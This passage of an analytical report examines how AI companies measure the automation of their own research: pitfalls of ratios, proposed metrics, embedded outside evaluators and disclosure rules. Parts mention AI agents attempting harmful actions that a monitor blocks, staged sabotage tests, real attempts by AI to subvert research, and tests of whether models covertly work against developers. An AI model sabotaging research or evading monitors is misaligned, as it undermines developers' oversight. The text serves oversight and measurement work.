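| All | 80% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

The overall success rate drops by 13 points because the mix of tasks changed, which is called a composition effect. An analyst can remove this effect by holding the mix constant. With the old mix, success would have risen from 80 to 87 per cent, a gain of 7 points. With the new mix, it would have risen from 55 to 67 per cent, a gain of 12 points. Neither choice of mix is more correct. A company can avoid this problem by publishing the success rate and the number of tasks for each level of difficulty.

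OpenAI partly does this when it separates two-to-four-hour tasks from four-to-eight-hour ones. But the mix of tasks can change within a group. Agents succeed much less often at building environments than at monitoring training runs, so if researchers assigned more building and less monitoring, the success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks could fall even as agents improved at both. Assigning many more easy monitoring jobs would raise the rate even if agents had not improved.

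### Changes in the denominator

A ratio also changes when only its denominator changes. Suppose 100 researchers each work a day while their agents run for 310 agent-workdays, which gives OpenAI's ratio of 3.1. If 20 of the researchers go on holiday and leave their agents running, the ratio rises to 3.9, although the agents do no extra work. OpenAI measured its ratio in mid-August, when some staff may well have been away. The ratio had at least tripled since early June, and holidays could explain only a small part of that rise.

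Code per engineer can fall for a similar reason. Say 100 engineers each merge 800 lines a day, and then 50 colleagues from other departments start using agents to merge 50 lines a day each. The average per contributor drops from 800 to 550 lines, even though every engineer merges as much as before and the company merges more in total.

The choice of denominator can also make a number look small. In August, Anthropic's monitor blocked one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that agents made, according to Mint. That is more than 21,000 blocked actions in a month. If agents split the same work into twice as many steps, the rate would halve even if they attempted the same number of harmful actions. Publishing the count next to the rate would let readers notice that the number of blocked actions had not fallen.

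### Double counting and targets

One piece of work can appear in several statistics. Suppose an agent spends six hours writing and testing 500 lines of code that change how a model is trained, and the company adopts the change. The company can count this work in its agent runtime, its merged code, its successful tasks and its adopted changes. If agents do twice as many pieces of work of this kind the next year, all four totals can double. A reader who treats them as separate gains might multiply them and wrongly conclude that AI's contribution has grown sixteenfold.

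A measure can also lose its meaning once a company rewards people for raising it (Goodhart's law). For example, suppose AI leads 30 of a research team's 100 tasks, and the manager wants 40. The team could reach 40 by no longer guiding the agent step by step on ten other tasks, which would then count as AI-led. If agents succeeded at nine of those tasks with guidance but succeed at only six without it, the team would meet its target but complete three fewer tasks.

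Chan and colleagues note that a company could also understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that researchers might play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations. The number of code commits, which they suggest as a measure of researchers' performance, could instead be inflated.

### Fourteen metrics for automated research

Distortion in one measure is easier to notice when a second is used alongside it. In the example of the manager's target, a count of failed tasks would have exposed the failures that came with the extra AI-led work. Partly for this reason, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026 rather than a single index. The table groups them by what they mainly track and gives the paper's ratings of how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

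| Mainly tracks | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the work | AI's scores on tests of research skills | High | Low |
| | Scores of AI alone, people alone and both together | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Staff reports of AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
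| | Division of computing power between uses | Moderate to high | High |
| | Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Pace of AI progress | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Human oversight | Share of staged sabotage attempts that monitoring catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Tests for deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour | High | Low to moderate |
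| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| | Defects in AI's work, by how closely people reviewed it | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Several metrics could go in more than one group. For example, a staff survey can also show whether AI helps safety teams as much as it helps the teams that make models more capable. The oversight metrics are there because automation can widen what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Agents produce more work to check, and a company that automates research may employ fewer people who could check it.

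One metric can also help to interpret another. For example, how a company divides its computing power can show whether a rising capital share comes from running more agents or from larger training runs. A company may also run more agents because it is growing, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power those agents use with the computing power that serves customers. Two metrics together can also reveal a danger that neither shows alone. A larger role for AI in high-stakes decisions may be harmless if its work is reliable, but it would be a serious concern if defects were also rising.

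Anthropic's published figures cover few of the metrics in the oversight group. Its count of blocked actions comes closest to the metric for attempts at subversion, but a monitor can also block an honest mistake. Chan and colleagues would record how severe each incident was and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

Even a full set of metrics could give little warning of a sudden change. Chan and colleagues point out that many metrics record automation only after it has happened, and that automating a last bottleneck could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics. Suppose AI takes over tasks that used to fill 90 of every 100 hours of research and does them instantly. By Amdahl's law, research becomes ten times as fast. If AI then takes over nine of the ten remaining hours, its share of the original work rises only from 90 to 99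 per cent, but research becomes a hundred times as fast as it was at the start.

### Who should collect the metrics

Companies hold most of the data, and Chan and colleagues advise them to start with what is easy to collect. Test scores and staff surveys can show whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. Staff numbers, the capital share and how computing power is divided give a first idea of how far automation has gone. To track oversight, companies can start by recording AI's role in major decisions, how researchers spend their time and what agents may do without approval.

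Outside researchers can use public sources to estimate staff numbers and compute use. They can also write survey questions and time-tracking software for companies to use, which would make results easier to compare.

For governments, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting of AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, how computing power is divided, and the capital share. Information about computing power is especially sensitive because competitors could learn from it how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them. In 2024, many companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they use for the first stage of training.

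A government could publish just an industry total, but that keeps each company's figure private only if enough companies contribute. If two report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. A total or average can also hide how far ahead one company is, which is what the public most needs to know. If AI leads 60 per cent of the work at one company and 10 per cent at each of four others, the published average is 20 per cent.

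### A reporting standard

The problems with these ratios suggest that a company should state nine things about any figure it publishes. The table applies them to Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research and development, using the account of the method in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

| Item | What to state | Anthropic's 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What the figure counts | Work, sorted into types of task |
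| Numerator | Which cases qualify | Work that Claude leads while people supervise |
| Denominator | The total from which they come | About 15,000 tasks under 542 headings, 378 of them at the finest level |
| Coverage | Which people, systems and work the figure includes | Tasks found in work records, Slack and other documents from July 2026 |
| Weights | How much each case counts | Not given |
| Uncertain cases | Whether they count as yes, as no or not at all | Not given |
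| Judge | Who or what decided each case | Claude studied how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude judge rated them |
| Check on the judge | How often people agreed with it on a sample | Not given |
| Comparison period | The earlier date, and whether the method was the same | Under 1% in February 2026; sameness of method not given |

The claim does well on the first four items. Its levels come from a published scale, and with 15,000 tasks, chance would hardly affect the result if Anthropic drew the sample well.

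The missing weights could change the figure greatly. If the 26 per cent refers to the 378 finest headings, Claude leads about 98 of them. The average heading covers about 40 tasks. Claude would lead 52 per cent of all the tasks if those 98 headings covered 80 tasks each, but 13 per cent if they covered 20 each.

The comparison with February also needs a sentence of explanation, because the sample comes from July. Anthropic may have taken the July tasks and rated how people would have done them in February. The rise then couldn't come from a change in the mix of tasks. Or it may have drawn up a separate list for February, and some of the rise could then come from kinds of work that barely existed at the time, such as looking after large groups of agents.

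Stating the coverage can also resolve an apparent contradiction. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers one model, while the filing covers the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. Anthropic thus reached the same conclusion about the threshold as Cotra did, but based it on what it expects rather than on what it has observed in current models.

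### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can state all nine items and still get the number wrong, so someone outside the company has to be able to check it. Public tests are not enough. In June, Anthropic wrote that benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring that speedup requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

After several companies endorsed the idea of embedding outside evaluators, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). To make such evaluations credible, the letter asks companies to choose evaluators that they neither own nor govern and with which they have no other significant business. Evaluators should control what they write, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had and on what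 terms. Companies should also let in several organisations and encourage them to say where they disagree.

Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October. This is separate from METR's earlier study of Anthropic's acceleration. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise in testing frontier models and independence, which rules out holding shares in Anthropic. The letter's condition on other business is stricter than a ban on shares. Accenture, a consulting company, may or may not meet it, depending on what else it does for Anthropic.

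OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
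| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find faults |

These assignments are useful, but none involves measuring how much AI contributes to OpenAI's research. The company's figures on agent runtime, success rates and its research intern would therefore still lack an outside check like the one METR made at Anthropic.

The evaluators also have less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that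 evaluators can ask for more names, that no standards for such programmes exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

The lack of Slack access matters especially for measuring automation. Evaluators who see only code, models and training data would find plenty of evidence of what agents did, but much less evidence of the human work that belongs in the denominator.

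### Voluntary and mandatory disclosure

Almost all public information about automated AI research depends on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these releases patchy and argues that carefully designed transparency measures could improve access to this information. Existing laws cover related matters but don't require the figures discussed here. Chan and colleagues mention a California law under which large developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but a developer could comply without saying how much of its research AI does. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute.

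Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory and be enforced by auditors, government agencies and international bodies. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Dario Amodei's second essay on slowing AI development sets out five elements he thinks any effective law should contain at a minimum. Amodei also opposes a broad federal override of state laws. But Ghaffary reported in September that President Trump had rejected new rules, and that Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. The White House accord under which companies promised to work with outside evaluators is voluntary.

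The case for disclosure is that the speed of AI progress determines how soon its risks arrive, and people outside the companies cannot observe that speed directly. Under voluntary reporting, a company can stop publishing a figure once it becomes alarming, or publish only the measure that looks best.

The main argument against disclosure is that helping others go faster would worsen the risks METR is worried about. McCandlish made this argument for Anthropic's redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. It is a serious objection to publishing research methods but a weak one to publishing how a company counted, because a rival would gain nothing useful from knowing whether OpenAI's agent-hours include waiting or whether Anthropic gave all 378 headings equal weight. The argument is stronger for raw totals of computing power and staff, which companies could report confidentially.

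Companies that expect regulators to act on a number have more reason to distort it, so mandatory reporting would need audits to be of much use. A law could also fix a metric that soon becomes useless, and Chan and colleagues expect that any set of metrics will need updating. Legislators could instead require companies to state the nine items for whatever figures they publish. That rule would still work as the way AI does research changes, but it would make companies harder to compare and would still let them choose which figures to publish. Requiring a few common metrics and reviewing the list every year would avoid the worst problems of both approaches, provided that the regulator had staff who understood the measurements.
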